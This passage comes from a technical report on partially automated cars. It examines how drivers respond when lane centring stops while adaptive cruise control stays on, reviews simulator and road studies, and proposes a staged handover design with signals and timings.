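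*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) gives the same quantity for two bends that meet British design standards. It is 1.6 s for a radius of 500 m at 60 mph and 2.7 s for a radius of 2,000 m at 70 mph. The formula above reproduces both figures only if the distance to the line is 1.825 m, because the paper treats the car as a point in the middle of a lane 3.65 m wide. By the time that point reaches the line, half the car is in the next lane. The side of a car 1.8 m wide reaches the line sooner, after 1.1 s on the first bend and 1.9 s on the second. Published times to lane crossing are therefore comparable only if they are measured from the same part of the car.

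A car can cross the line without crashing if the space beyond it is clear. With a hard shoulder 2.5 m wide beyond the line, the car on the 800 m bend would take about 2.5 s to reach the far side of the shoulder. On a two-way road, the adjoining lane may contain an oncoming lorry, so the line is the right limit to use. A car that stops turning always leaves its lane towards the outside of the bend, so the direction of the bend determines which side matters.

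### The car speeds up on an exit ramp

Suppose a driver is following a lorry at 20 m/s with ACC set to 30 m/s. The driver steers onto an exit ramp and lane centring cancels. The driver therefore expects the car to coast, a common expectation in the survey by Kim and colleagues. But ACC is still on, and because the lorry has stayed on the motorway, the car accelerates towards its set speed.

Sideways acceleration in a bend is *v*² / *R*, where *v* is the car's speed and *R* is the bend's radius. On a ramp with a radius of 150 m, it is 20² / 150 = 2.7 m/s² at the original 20 m/s and 24² / 150 = 3.8 m/s² at 24 m/s, so a 20% rise in speed needs 44% more grip. If ACC accelerates at 1 m/s² and does not slow for bends, the car gains those 4 m/s in four seconds, over a distance of 88 m. If the car had coasted instead, losing perhaps 0.5 m/s each second, it would have slowed to 18 m/s in the same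 time, and its sideways acceleration would have been 2.2 m/s².

A dry road can usually supply well over 3.8 m/s², so the car would probably not slide at this point. The driver would feel it leaning and would have to steer more than expected. The danger is greater on a wet ramp, or if the driver lets the car keep speeding up. At the full set speed of 30 m/s, the car would need 6.0 m/s² to follow the ramp. It would reach that speed after 250 m, which is slightly longer than a right-angled turn at this radius.

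Switching lane centring back on would not solve the problem. The UN steering regulation caps the sideways acceleration that such a system may produce at 3 m/s² (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*). On a curve with a 150 m radius, the car reaches that limit at 21.2 m/s, just over a second after it starts to accelerate.

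### The car steers but does not brake

The driver of the invented car presses the accelerator to get past a slow stretch and then leaves a foot on the pedal. Lane centring keeps steering, but ACC will not brake for the vehicle ahead.

In this example, the car and the vehicle ahead both travel at 30 m/s with a gap of two seconds, or 60 m. The vehicle ahead brakes at 3 m/s², the driver's foot keeps the car at a constant speed, and once the driver reacts the car brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver starts braking after *T* seconds, the car has already closed 1.5*T*² metres of the gap, and it closes the same distance again before its speed matches that of the vehicle ahead. To avoid contact, 3*T*² must be less than 60, so the driver has 4.5 s to start braking. If the driver's foot is accelerating the car at 0.5 m/s², the driver has 4.0 s. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the car's speed is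 constant until the driver brakes, the driver has only two seconds, the same as the original gap.

Drivers who expect a car to brake for them are slow to brake themselves. In a study by M. S. Young and others that Paula and colleagues cite, drivers using ACC and lane centring together braked 1.0 to 1.5 s later than manual drivers when the system did not respond to a braking vehicle. Paula and colleagues put manual braking reactions in urgent, surprising situations at 0.8 to 1.3 s. Adding the two ranges gives a reaction time of 1.8 to 2.8 s, which is soon enough when the vehicle ahead brakes gently but usually too late when it brakes hard.

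*How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin, 2019) also compared drivers' braking under ordinary cruise control with their braking when ACC failed without warning. According to Mole and colleagues, drivers reacted more slowly to the ACC failures than in manual driving, and more slowly still when the failure was less critical. In both studies ACC was supposed to be working. A driver with a foot on the accelerator might be more alert, or might have further to move it to reach the brake. Automatic emergency braking may still activate, but an assessor has to check whether it does so with the accelerator pressed.

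### The driver's response removes the remaining function

Suppose lane centring stops and the driver notices, then taps the brake to gain time. In the invented car, this also switches ACC off. The driver now has to control the speed too, but may think only the steering has changed. If the driver takes three seconds to realise this, an electric car that slows at 2 m/s² with no pedal pressed loses 6 m/s (22 km/h), and a following car that keeps its speed gets 9 m closer. This is uncomfortable in dense traffic, though harmless on an empty road.

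The harm is usually smaller than when nobody steers, because the driver can feel the car slowing, but it is harder to predict because it depends on what a surprised driver does first. Paula and colleagues had a simulated car brake hard for no reason with a lorry close behind it, so the correct response was to press the accelerator. Of 32 drivers, 25 failed to override the braking this way, although half of the group had read instructions modelled on real owner's manuals. An assessor should therefore follow the transition table from the inputs drivers are likely to make, usually grabbing the wheel and braking, rather than assume they will find the one input that helps.

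### What drivers did when Super Cruise disengaged

*Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, provides the most detailed record of real drivers losing lane centring. Fourteen people from the Boston area each drove a 2018 Cadillac CT6 for a month between April 2018 and May 2019. They had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Cameras recorded their faces, their hands, the instrument panel and the road.

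The drivers covered 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on. The system ended hands-free driving and requested an immediate takeover 265 times, or about once every 21 miles, though the count for individual drivers ranged from 0 to 52. The causes included faults, construction zones and drivers who had accelerated beyond what ACC could brake for, so drivers triggered a few of these events themselves. Gershon and colleagues analysed the 187 events in which Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds and the cameras showed the driver's eyes and hands. In 89% of them the car went to ACC only, and in the other 11% to manual driving.

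Before the request, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time. Most had at least one hand on it within about 1.5 s of the request. Drivers who had been hands-free took an average of 2.4 s to resume steering, compared with 1.8 s for those who already had a hand on the wheel.

Their gaze took much longer to recover. The share of glances at the road fell from 83% in the five seconds before the request to 68% in the five seconds after it, while the share at the instrument panel rose from 8% to 27%. Drivers also shifted their gaze more often, 1,218 times across all events in the ten seconds after the request, compared with 845 in the ten seconds before. Long glances at the road became rare, and the 85th percentile of glance duration there fell from 6.6 s to 1.8 s. The share of glances at the road began to recover after about six seconds but stayed below its earlier level.

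Gershon and colleagues think that the drivers were probably trying to find out why the system had disengaged or what state it was in. If so, the transition itself drew their eyes away from the road when they had to steer. The average look at the instrument panel after a disengagement lasted 0.84 s. In the earlier calculation, an unsteered car moves 0.22 m sideways in that time on the straight road and 0.40 m on the 800 m bend, which is almost half the distance to the line.

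The Cadillacs did not drift like this, because Super Cruise kept steering until the driver did. The drivers in the study were responding to a signal while the car still held its lane, so their times cannot be compared directly with the calculated limits. A time of 2.4 s does not show that drivers have a second to spare on a straight road with a 3.4 s limit, or that they would all leave the lane on a bend with a 1.3 s limit. In a car that stops steering at once, some drivers would react faster because they would see or feel the drift, but others would react much later because a small grey icon is not a takeover request. The averages also do not show the slowest responses, which matter most for safety.

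A larger study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration offers some reassurance about transitions that cars announce. Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, lent ten cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 70,384 miles with both functions on, and no request to intervene was associated with a crash or near-crash. The analysis included 118 requests that came while the driver's hands were off the wheel. With no crashes or near-crashes in 118 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, so the result rules out frequent events but not occasional ones. It also covers only requests to intervene, so it does not show what happened when a function stopped with little or no warning.

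### Simulator experiments without a warning

Researchers call it a silent failure when automation stops working properly without alerting the driver. Mole and colleagues point out that a purely visual alert is equivalent to no alert when the icon is outside the driver's view. Many partial transitions are therefore silent failures in practice, even though the car displays an alert.

*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar situation, with NDRTs standing for non-driving-related tasks. Thirty drivers travelled along a three-lane motorway at 70 mph in a moving-base simulator, with their hands and feet off the controls. The automation switched off twelve times for each driver, with no request or warning. Each time, the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees and the dashboard display stopped showing the automation as engaged.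 Half of the failures happened on straight sections and half on bends with a radius of 1,000 m. Participants read words on roadside signs in both of their drives, and in one they also searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen.

The drivers eventually took over after all 360 failures. They took 2.41 s on average on straight sections and 1.52 s on bends, where the car's heading soon looked wrong. They still left their lane more often on bends (32 times) than on straight sections (18 times). Louw and colleagues counted a lane excursion only when the centre of the car crossed the line, so these 50 excursions, in 356 usable cases, were serious. Thirty-five happened during the drive with the touchscreen task. Mean takeover times for the two drives were 1.49 s and 2.18 s. The results text gives the longer time for the drive without the touchscreen task, but the paper's argument requires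 the opposite, so the two figures are probably swapped.

A quick response on a bend was therefore not always a safe one. By the formula above, a car that continued straight at 70 mph on a bend of 1,000 m radius would reach the line in about 1.4 s, before the average driver in this experiment had begun to steer. The simulated car may have drifted more slowly, given how little its wheel moved.

The drivers' gaze shifted much as it did in the Cadillacs. Without the touchscreen task, the share of fixations on the display and steering wheel rose from 19% before the failure to 33% in the two seconds after it, when the automation had already stopped steering. The share on the road fell from 75% to 64%.

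Ordinary drivers would probably do worse. Louw and colleagues had told participants that the automation would fail, and the average response time fell from 2.21 s at the first failure in a series to 1.57 s at the third. The cars also switched to full manual control, so they could slow down as well as drift, and the instructions mentioned a change of speed as a sign of failure. A driver whose ACC is still on would not get that sign.

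Mole and colleagues studied how drivers' responses depend on the time available. Twenty people supervised a simulated car travelling at 8 m/s on bends with a radius of 80 m, with their hands resting loosely on the wheel. During each 15-second trial, the steering developed an error. The most severe errors would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 s, while the slightest would not have done so before the trial ended. Participants pulled a paddle to take over. Each completed 192 trials, half of them while also listening for target letters.

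For each extra second that a gentler failure allowed, drivers took about 0.64 s longer to respond and kept about 0.36 s as additional margin, so neither their reaction time nor their safety margin was fixed. The fitted line is time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available. An average driver takes over after 1.1 s when 2.2 s are available, and after 2.7 s when 4.7 s are available. A slow drift on a straight road therefore leaves less margin than its long time to the line suggests, because drivers also notice it later. Responses also varied more when more time was available. Most of the variation was between trials by the same driver, so a driver who reacted well once might not do so again.

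The listening task cut the remaining margin by about 0.1 s and made the first steering correction about 12% weaker. Only nine trials (0.25%) ended off the road, but the participants faced one failure after another with nothing else to look at, and Mole and colleagues consider their predictions from the experiment a best case. For a failure that allows two seconds, they predict that 1.3% of drivers would leave the lane, or 4.4% with the listening task. If surprise adds one second to the response, the figure exceeds 75% on both of their example bends. The prediction depends heavily on that extra second, which comes from studies in which drivers received a takeover request, so its size for silent failures is a guess.

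Paula and colleagues surprised 32 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. The car drove faultlessly for 8.7 km, then entered a bend with a radius of 190 m too fast for its 3 m/s² limit on sideways acceleration, which allows at most about 86 km/h there. It ran wide into the path of an oncoming vehicle. A warning to take over the steering came 0.35 s after the car crossed the centre line. The researchers had observed the same late warning in road tests, with a slightly longer delay. One driver had been steering manually. None of the other 31 kept the car in its lane.

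The car was still steering, though not enough, so its mode had not changed, but the drivers' answers are still relevant here. All of them said the car was close to the centre line or crossing it when they realised they had to act. Their steering reaction times were 1.18 to 1.74 s, including the time to bring their hands back to the wheel. Shen and Neyens, as summarised by Paula and colleagues, did simulate a sudden loss of lane centring, on straight roads and on bends, and also found slower steering responses than in manual driving.

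Taking the wheel does not immediately restore normal driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes research by Navarro and others in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle swerved further sideways and came closer to hitting it than drivers who had been steering throughout.

Two papers study a related problem, in which the automation fails without warning but stays on. In every automated trial of *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated Level 2 car steered towards a side collision with a motorcycle and gave no warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) also focuses on cars that misjudge the situation and so issue no takeover request. Because no function drops out in these failures, the papers offer little evidence on how long a driver takes to realise that one has.

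### Comparing the two times

The results of Paula and colleagues suggest that a driver without a useful signal starts to react when the car is visibly out of place. To include this in the calculation, suppose the driver of the invented car is watching the road, notices nothing until the car is 0.3 m off centre, and then needs 1.18 to 1.74 s to steer.

| | Straight road, 0.5° error | Bend, 800 m radius |
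|---|---|---|
| Car is 0.3 m off centre | 1.1 s | 0.7 s |
| Car reaches the line | 3.4 s | 1.3 s |
| Driver begins to steer | 2.3 to 2.9 s | 1.9 to 2.5 s |
| Car's position at that moment | 0.1 to 0.3 m inside the line | 1.2 to 2.5 m over the line |

On the straight road, the driver barely stays in the lane. On the bend, the car is well into the next lane before the driver starts to correct, and it will go further before it turns back. The bend result is fairly robust. Even if the front wheels took a full second to straighten, the car would reach the line after 1.7 s, still before the driver acted unless the driver spotted the drift much earlier. The straight-road result is fragile because it assumes an attentive driver and uses reaction times from people who had an oncoming car in front of them. A gentle drift on an empty motorway is less urgent, so the response would come later, based on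 Mole and colleagues' findings. A single glance at the display at the wrong moment would use up most of the remaining margin.

An assessor should also ask when to start timing the failure. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, compared the lane-detection status that 13 production models displayed on real roads with the confidence of a separate camera system watching the same markings. In half of the periods when the camera system had low confidence for two seconds or more, the car kept showing the lane as detected throughout. The share was 10% for Honda, 50% for Toyota and 54% for Hyundai. When the display and the camera system disagreed in this way and the driver was applying little force to the wheel, the car's position varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both indicated that the lane was visible. The recordings suggest that a car may begin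 to wander before its display changes, but they came from difficult driving and cannot show what caused the extra movement, and the camera system can also be wrong.

For a real car, the assessor should measure how far the car drifts after lane centring stops, both on a straight and on the tightest bend where the function operates, and record the assumed reaction time with each result. If the car reaches the lane line before even an attentive driver could act, a better icon is not enough, and the car has to keep steering for a while or slow down.

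## How to choose what stays on and how to tell the driver

When lane centring stops or the driver overrides it, the car can keep ACC running, cancel everything, keep steering until the driver takes hold of the wheel, fade the steering out, slow down, or share the steering with the driver. Many designs combine two of these. The choice determines how much the signal has to achieve, so designers should make it before they design the signal.

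### What the car does next

Keeping ACC on helps a driver who is steering round a piece of tyre and may not be watching the lorry in front, because the car still brakes for it. Owners have probably also met this behaviour before, since steering did not cancel ACC in any of the nine brands whose manuals Kim and colleagues read. The drawbacks are that a working ACC makes the whole system seem to be working and that it may speed up the car on an exit ramp.

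A designer can remove the ramp problem by separating ACC's braking from its acceleration. After lane centring stops, the car still brakes for traffic but does not accelerate until the driver presses the accelerator or the start button. On the ramp in the earlier example, it would stay at 20 m/s instead of gaining 4 m/s in four seconds. This adds a mode, and a driver may wonder why the car does not speed up when the road clears, but drivers can notice this confusion and it does little harm.

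Cancelling everything makes the car much simpler. If the invented car switched ACC off whenever lane centring stopped, only two of its 13 possible uncommanded partial transitions would remain, and both begin with the accelerator. The driver would also feel the car slow, which is a better cue than a grey icon. However, the car stops controlling its gap just when the driver is dealing with something else. A car that was following 60 m behind another vehicle at 30 m/s would now coast, losing 0.5 m/s each second. If the vehicle ahead starts braking at 3 m/s² just as the coasting begins, the driver has 5.1 s to start braking at 6 m/s². ACC would have started braking by itself. An electric car with strong regenerative braking would instead slow sharply in front of whoever is behind, and would do so repeatedly on a road with worn markings.

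When Super Cruise itself ends hands-free driving, it keeps steering until the driver takes over. This works when the car can still detect its lane, such as at the end of a mapped road, but is much less useful when the lane markings have gone. The designer also has to decide what counts as taking hold of the wheel. If a touch is enough, a hand resting on the rim will end the steering too early. If the car waits for steering force, a driver holding the wheel properly on a straight road may still hear the alarm, because the road requires no steering. Continued steering also does not make every disengagement feel orderly. In AAA's *Active Driving Assistance* (2020), a road test by the American motoring organisation, test drivers worried about sudden Super Cruise disengagements with little or no warning.

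Fading the steering out gradually needs a signal at the start, because without one the fade mainly delays the moment when the driver notices. Suppose lane centring reduces its steering evenly to nothing over *T* seconds on a bend. After *t* seconds, the car is about *v*²*t*³ / (6*RT*) from its proper path. At 30 m/s on the 800 m bend, the car crosses the line after 2.7 s with a four-second fade, compared with 1.3 s with an abrupt cut-off. But the loss is also harder to notice. The car takes 1.9 s to drift 0.3 m off centre, so a driver who reacts only to its position, with the reaction times used earlier, starts steering after 3.0 to 3.6 s. By then the car is 0.4 to 1.3 m over the line.

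A fade is more useful once the driver's hands are turning the wheel. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes some cars in which the wheel resists strongly at first, then the resistance drops quickly as the driver keeps turning. This smooths the change from hands-free to hands-on driving and makes a brief knock on the wheel less likely to move the car.

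Slowing the car makes a crash less severe but hardly helps an unsteered car stay in its lane. Braking at 2 m/s² from the moment the steering stops delays the line crossing by less than 0.1 s on the same bend, and by about 0.5 s on the straight road with a heading error of 0.5°. Slowing in advance works better, since a car that enters the bend at 20 m/s has 1.9 s before it reaches the line. A driver who feels the car slow gently behind other traffic may also mistake this for normal ACC operation.

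### Sharing the steering

Researchers distinguish between trading a task, when the human and the machine do it at different times, and sharing it, when they do it together. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, apply the distinction to each control separately, so a driver can share the steering with the car while adaptive cruise control alone manages the speed. In the form of shared steering they debate, a motor adds a guiding force to the steering wheel, which stays directly linked to the front wheels. The driver can feel where the car would go and push against the force.

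Supporters want shared steering mainly because it keeps the driver involved and able to catch the automation's errors. A driver who never stops steering also has less of a handover to miss. Critics reply that it performs only slightly better than manual driving. De Winter and colleagues disagreed among themselves and eventually settled on the compromise that sharing control works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading control works better in simple ones. They found only a few studies comparing the two directly. A quiet motorway is about as simple as driving gets, so their compromise does not favour sharing on the roads where people use lane centring most.

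Manufacturers already sell a modest version of this, called cooperative steering. Lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane, so swerving round the tyre causes no transition if the car stays between the lines. The designer still needs a rule for what happens when the driver crosses a line.

The main evidence on cooperative steering is a survey by Mueller and colleagues for IIHS. Between August 2023 and March 2024, 1,260 US owners took the online survey about Tesla's Autopilot, GM's Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, about 315 for each system. All drove at least once a week and used the system at least sometimes. To qualify, they also had to identify the part of an instrument display that shows whether the car is helping to steer. Only the Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative.

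Owners watched three videos filmed from a car of their own brand with its automation on. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup and trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line. In the last, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car passed. After each video, owners said what they would do with the steering and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

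| Scenario | Answer | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan | Owners of cooperative systems, adjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Steer to one side | 11% | 16% | 22% | 22% | 36% more likely (3 to 77) |
| Pickup on the line | Steer to one side | 27% | 33% | 39% | 37% | 26% more likely (8 to 45) |
| Pickup weaving | Steer to one side | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% | 29% more likely (12 to 46) |
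| Clear road | No hands on wheel | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% | 3% less likely (34 less to 41 more) |
| Pickup on the line | No hands on wheel | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% | 40% less likely (9 to 61) |
| Pickup weaving | No hands on wheel | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% | 48% less likely (22 to 67) |

The steering comparisons adjust for what owners said they would do without the system, and the hands comparisons adjust for how often they usually drove hands-free. The relative figures can make the differences seem larger than they are. Beside the weaving pickup, about 10 in 100 Tesla and GM owners would have kept their hands off the wheel, compared with about 5 in 100 Ford and Nissan owners. The pattern still holds between similar products. Tesla and Nissan both required hands on the wheel, and 9% of Tesla owners chose "no hands" compared with 3% of Nissan owners. GM and Ford both allowed hands-free driving, and the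 figures were 11% for GM and 7% for Ford.

Owners gave these answers at a screen, and an owner who intends to hold the wheel may not do so at the end of a long drive. The study compared two brands that have cooperative steering with two that don't, so the effect of cooperative steering is hard to separate from other differences between the brands and their buyers. Slightly more Ford and Nissan owners (18% in each group) than Tesla (13%) or GM owners (16%) preferred to be involved in the steering, so some of the effect may come from who buys the cars. Mueller and colleagues also could not measure how hard each wheel resists the driver, and some systems that stay on resist so much that owners complain of fighting them.

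Owners' beliefs cannot easily explain the difference, because most people in all four groups thought their lane centring stayed on when they steered. In IIHS's summary, Mueller suggested that owners of the other systems may avoid steering because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again", which is plausible but untested. Most Tesla and GM owners had not noticed that steering switches lane centring off, which weakens the usual argument for that design, that a clean break prevents mode confusion. A designer can reasonably prefer cooperative steering for small corrections because it removes a transition that many drivers misunderstand, but the survey does not show that it prevents crashes.

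### What the driver needs to know

After lane centring stops, the driver needs to know that the car is no longer steering, that it is still controlling its speed, and that they have to steer. A grey steering icon conveys at most the first. "Steer now. Cruise still on" covers all three in five words, with the urgent part first. The same pattern works for other partial modes. If the driver's foot on the accelerator has suspended the car's braking, the message could be "Brake yourself. Car still steering".

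The system can wait to explain the change until the driver has control. Across 187 disengagements in the study of Super Cruise by Gershon and colleagues, drivers looked from the road to the instrument panel 262 times in the ten seconds before disengagement and 412 times in the ten seconds after. The 412 looks average more than two per disengagement, which suggests that drivers often could not find out what they wanted to know in one look. A long explanation on the panel would probably keep their eyes there longer.

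In *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues (2023) used earlier literature and five experiments with 146 people in total to draw up eight requirements for a display in a car with several levels of automation. They say the display should continuously show the current mode and the time left in it, show which mode comes next, and be easy to understand without overloading the driver. A countdown suits the end of a mapped road, but a car cannot count down to a worn lane line it has not reached.

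Their design groups Level 1 and Level 2 into a single mode because the driver has to stay involved in both. This suits a driver deciding whether to read a book, but it hides the transition at issue here, because an ambient light that showed their modes would stay the same colour when the car lost lane centring and kept ACC. They also recommend nudging drivers towards the right task instead of stating it directly, for example with a message that conditions allow work on a laptop. There is more reason to be direct when the car has stopped steering, and the survey of Level 2 displays by Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues found that a written instruction about the driver's hands worked better than changes to the graphics.

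### Display, sound, vibration or steering feel

Each channel can convey some things better than others, and each has a situation in which the driver will miss it.

| Channel | Best use | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument display | Showing the mode for as long as it lasts; short instructions | Driver is looking elsewhere, or looks at it instead of the road |
| Light at the edge of view | Showing that something has changed and how urgent it is | Bright sunlight; drivers have to learn what it means |
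| Tone | Getting attention wherever the driver is looking | Resembles other chimes; irritates if frequent |
| Spoken words | Telling the driver what to do | Takes about a second to hear; music or conversation can cover it |
| Wheel vibration | Directing attention to the steering | Hands are off the wheel |
| Steering feel | Showing continuously whether the car is steering | Hands are off the wheel; road camber can feel similar |

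Drivers in the Cadillacs usually had both hands off the wheel before a takeover request, so most of them would have missed an alert that only vibrated the wheel. They could feel a vibrating seat with their hands off the wheel, but it would not indicate that the alert is about the steering.

*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly all of these channels on the transition this report covers. In the simulator, lane centring stopped in sharp bends and where the markings had worn away, then resumed by itself, while ACC continued throughout. In dense fog, both functions stopped. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 came for three sessions over three weeks. One group had an ordinary visual display. The other also heard two falling notes when lane centring stopped, or three when both functions stopped, and felt three jerks in the steering wheel.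 The wheel was stiffer while the car was steering. A cloud on the instrument panel, designed for peripheral vision, turned yellow and then red as the automation neared a limit, and a message gave the cause and the right action.

The next table gives the car's average distance from the lane center after the functions stopped, in the first and last test drives.

| Situation | What stopped | Added signals, first and last drive | Visual display only, first and last drive |
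|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | Lane centring | 1.12 m, 0.64 m | 0.81 m, 0.65 m |
| Worn markings | Lane centring | 1.48 m, 1.01 m | 1.36 m, 1.14 m |
| Fog | Lane centring and ACC | 0.30 m, 0.29 m | 0.43 m, 0.43 m |

The added signals made a statistically significant difference only in fog. (These figures come from the paper's table, because its text reverses the two fog averages and gives lower figures for bends.) In the two situations where the car dropped to ACC alone, drivers improved with practice, but the signals did not clearly help them. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, after worn markings, cars in the last drive averaged more than 0.9 m off centre with either interface. In the 3.6 m lane used earlier, that would put a 1.8 m wide car over the line.

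Drivers did not learn from the tones which function had stopped, either. After the last drive, participants rated the false statement that ACC suspends in sharp bends, and Monsaingeon and colleagues scored the answers from 0 (wrong) to 10 (right). The group with the tones averaged 5.1 and the other group 6.0, which was not a significant difference. Two notes and three notes are easy to tell apart when played back to back, but a driver who hears one of them every few minutes has to remember what each one means. A spoken message can name the function, so the driver has no code to remember.

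The added signals also had drawbacks. Before the markings disappeared, drivers with the cloud spent 13% of their gaze time on the instrument panel, compared with 5% in the other group. They rated their workload at 21.6 out of 60, compared with 16.2. They steered better than the other group only in fog, yet their trust in the automation grew more between the first and last drives, so extra information may reassure drivers more than it helps them.

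An on-road comparison, *Impact of interface design on drivers’ behavior in partially automated cars*, had a similar result. A display that combined several channels with an outside view of the car on the road helped drivers understand the system but distracted them more than a conventional display. Drivers confused modes with both displays. *Indicating the limits of partially automated vehicles with drivers’ peripheral vision* was more encouraging. People who watched videos with a peripheral indicator of the system's limits took more actions before the system deactivated. But they weren't driving, so the indicator couldn't distract them from the road.

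Designers have tried placing the light nearer the driver's line of sight. *ADAS HMI using peripheral vision (2013)* describes a box of LEDs reflected in the windscreen, with the light's size, colour and movement indicating how urgent the warning is and which system it concerns. Drivers might then look at the panel less, but they would still have to learn what the signals mean. Sounds can also give specific information, and Kim found in simulator experiments that drivers trusted and accepted automation more when it used sounds to signal its manoeuvres. But trust is the wrong measure for warnings about a lost function, because a driver who trusts the car more may watch the road less.

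These experiments support using more than one channel, mainly because a driver who misses one may catch another. They give little reason to expect that adding channels will help the driver identify which function has dropped out, and a few plain words are probably better for that.

### How many alarms the driver would get

In the study by Gershon and colleagues, Super Cruise ended hands-free driving about once every 21 miles, or every 19 minutes at 65 mph. At that rate, someone who drives on motorways for five hours a week would have about 15 disengagements a week, or roughly 800 a year, though the number would vary greatly between drivers.

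That count leaves out transitions that begin with the driver's steering. AAA recorded 521 notable events on its test drives, about one every eight miles, and 73% of them involved lane keeping. If the driver had corrected the steering in each lane-keeping event, and each correction had cancelled lane centring, there would have been a transition about every 11 miles, or every ten minutes at 65 mph. The test is six years old and covered several makes, so this rate only indicates how quickly corrections could add to the total.

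Drivers also hear alarms unrelated to mode changes. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a forum post by Wilson that reproduces an IIHS release, reports 3,858 attention warnings in just over 12,000 miles of driving with Tesla's Autopilot. This second-hand figure works out to about one warning every three miles, or every three minutes at 65 mph. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. A car with both this warning rate and the disengagement rate would give about seven attention warnings for every disengagement, so a mode change needs a sound that drivers cannot mistake for an attention warning.

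A driver who hears a loud signal at every transition, rather than only at urgent ones, may start to ignore it out of habit. Suppose the driver is unready, with hands off the wheel or eyes off the road, in one-fifth of the 800 transitions a year. If the driver ignores the signal in 10% of those 160 transitions, they miss 16 a year that mattered.

A graded design uses sensors in the wheel and a camera facing the driver to estimate whether the driver is ready, then gives a ready driver a quiet signal and an unready one a loud signal. Loud signals are much rarer than when every signal is loud, so suppose an unready driver ignores only 5% of them but misses 60% of quiet ones. If the system misclassifies a fraction *m* of unready drivers as ready, the share of signals that unready drivers miss is 0.05(1 − *m*) + 0.6*m*. The graded design is better only if this share is below the 10% assumed for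 the always-loud design, which requires *m* to be below about 9%. If habit made drivers ignore 6% of signals in the always-loud design instead of 10%, *m* would have to be below about 2%.

These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows what a designer would have to measure. It may also overstate the graded design's safety for some people, because sensor errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across drivers. A driver whose sunglasses cause camera errors could get the quiet signal every time.

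Escalation reduces the harm from such errors. If the driver does not steer within two seconds of a quiet signal, a loud one follows. This works on a straight road, where the unsteered car in the earlier example has 3.4 s. On the bend it has 1.3 s, so every driver should get the loud signal at once unless the car keeps steering. The choice of signal should therefore depend on the time available as well as on the driver.

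### One transition designed from start to finish

The invented car's worst transition came when it lost the lane markings, and lane centring stopped silently while ACC carried on. Suppose the car now has sensors in the steering wheel rim, a camera facing the driver and a vibrating seat, and is travelling at 30 m/s on a mapped motorway. A better transition could work as follows.

1. **Start early.** The transition begins when the car has been unable to detect one of the two lane lines for half a second. Waiting for both to disappear would leave the car with nothing to steer by. The half-second delay stops gaps shorter than 15 m from setting off a signal, though starting at the loss of one line will still produce more transitions than the original design.

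2. **Keep steering for at least four seconds.** The car uses the remaining line, its recent path and the map. Drivers in the Cadillacs needed 2.4 s on average when their hands were off the wheel, so four seconds leaves a margin for slower ones. If the second line also disappears, the car has to steer from memory. To drift no more than 0.5 m in four seconds on a straight road, it must know its heading to within about 0.24°. On the 800 m bend, a 10% error in the map's curvature would take it 0.9 m off its path in that time, which is all the room it has. The designer should therefore demand an error below 5% or have the car slow down before such bends.

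3. **Keep gap control, but do not accelerate.** The driver may be surprised and needs the car to go on braking for traffic. Nobody needs it to speed up while responsibility for the steering is changing hands.

4. **Match the signal to the driver.** The display shows two hands on a wheel with the words "Steer now. Cruise still on". A driver who is holding the wheel and watching the road also feels a short vibration in the rim. For anyone else, the seat vibrates and a voice says "Steer now". If one-fifth of the 15 weekly transitions find the driver unready, that means about three spoken warnings a week. The extra transitions from the early start would add to both totals.

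5. **Escalate after two seconds.** If the driver has not taken over, the voice and seat vibration start for everyone, and the car slows at 1 m/s². This catches a driver whom the sensors misjudged. The slowing is gentle because traffic behind has had no warning, and it comes with words so that the driver does not mistake it for ordinary ACC braking.

6. **Release the steering gradually.** Lane centring fades out over one second after the driver has steered, or has gripped the wheel and watched the road, for half a second. Accepting a grip prevents the alarm from continuing on a straight road where no steering is necessary. Requiring the driver's eyes as well reduces the chance that a resting hand will end the steering.

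7. **Keep the new task visible.** The picture of hands on the wheel stays on the display for as long as the driver has to steer, beside a lit cruise symbol. A driver who missed the start can then recover with one look.

8. **Use one rule for the return.** Lane centring resumes by itself once the car has detected both lines for three seconds and is near the middle of the lane. The steering builds up over two seconds, with a soft rising sound. This happens however firmly the driver steered in the meantime, which removes the hidden difference between "suppressed" and "off" that caught the driver in the earlier three-event sequence. It also spares the driver a button press after every worn stretch. Some drivers will not want the steering back, so the driver must be able to resist it easily and switch it off with one button.

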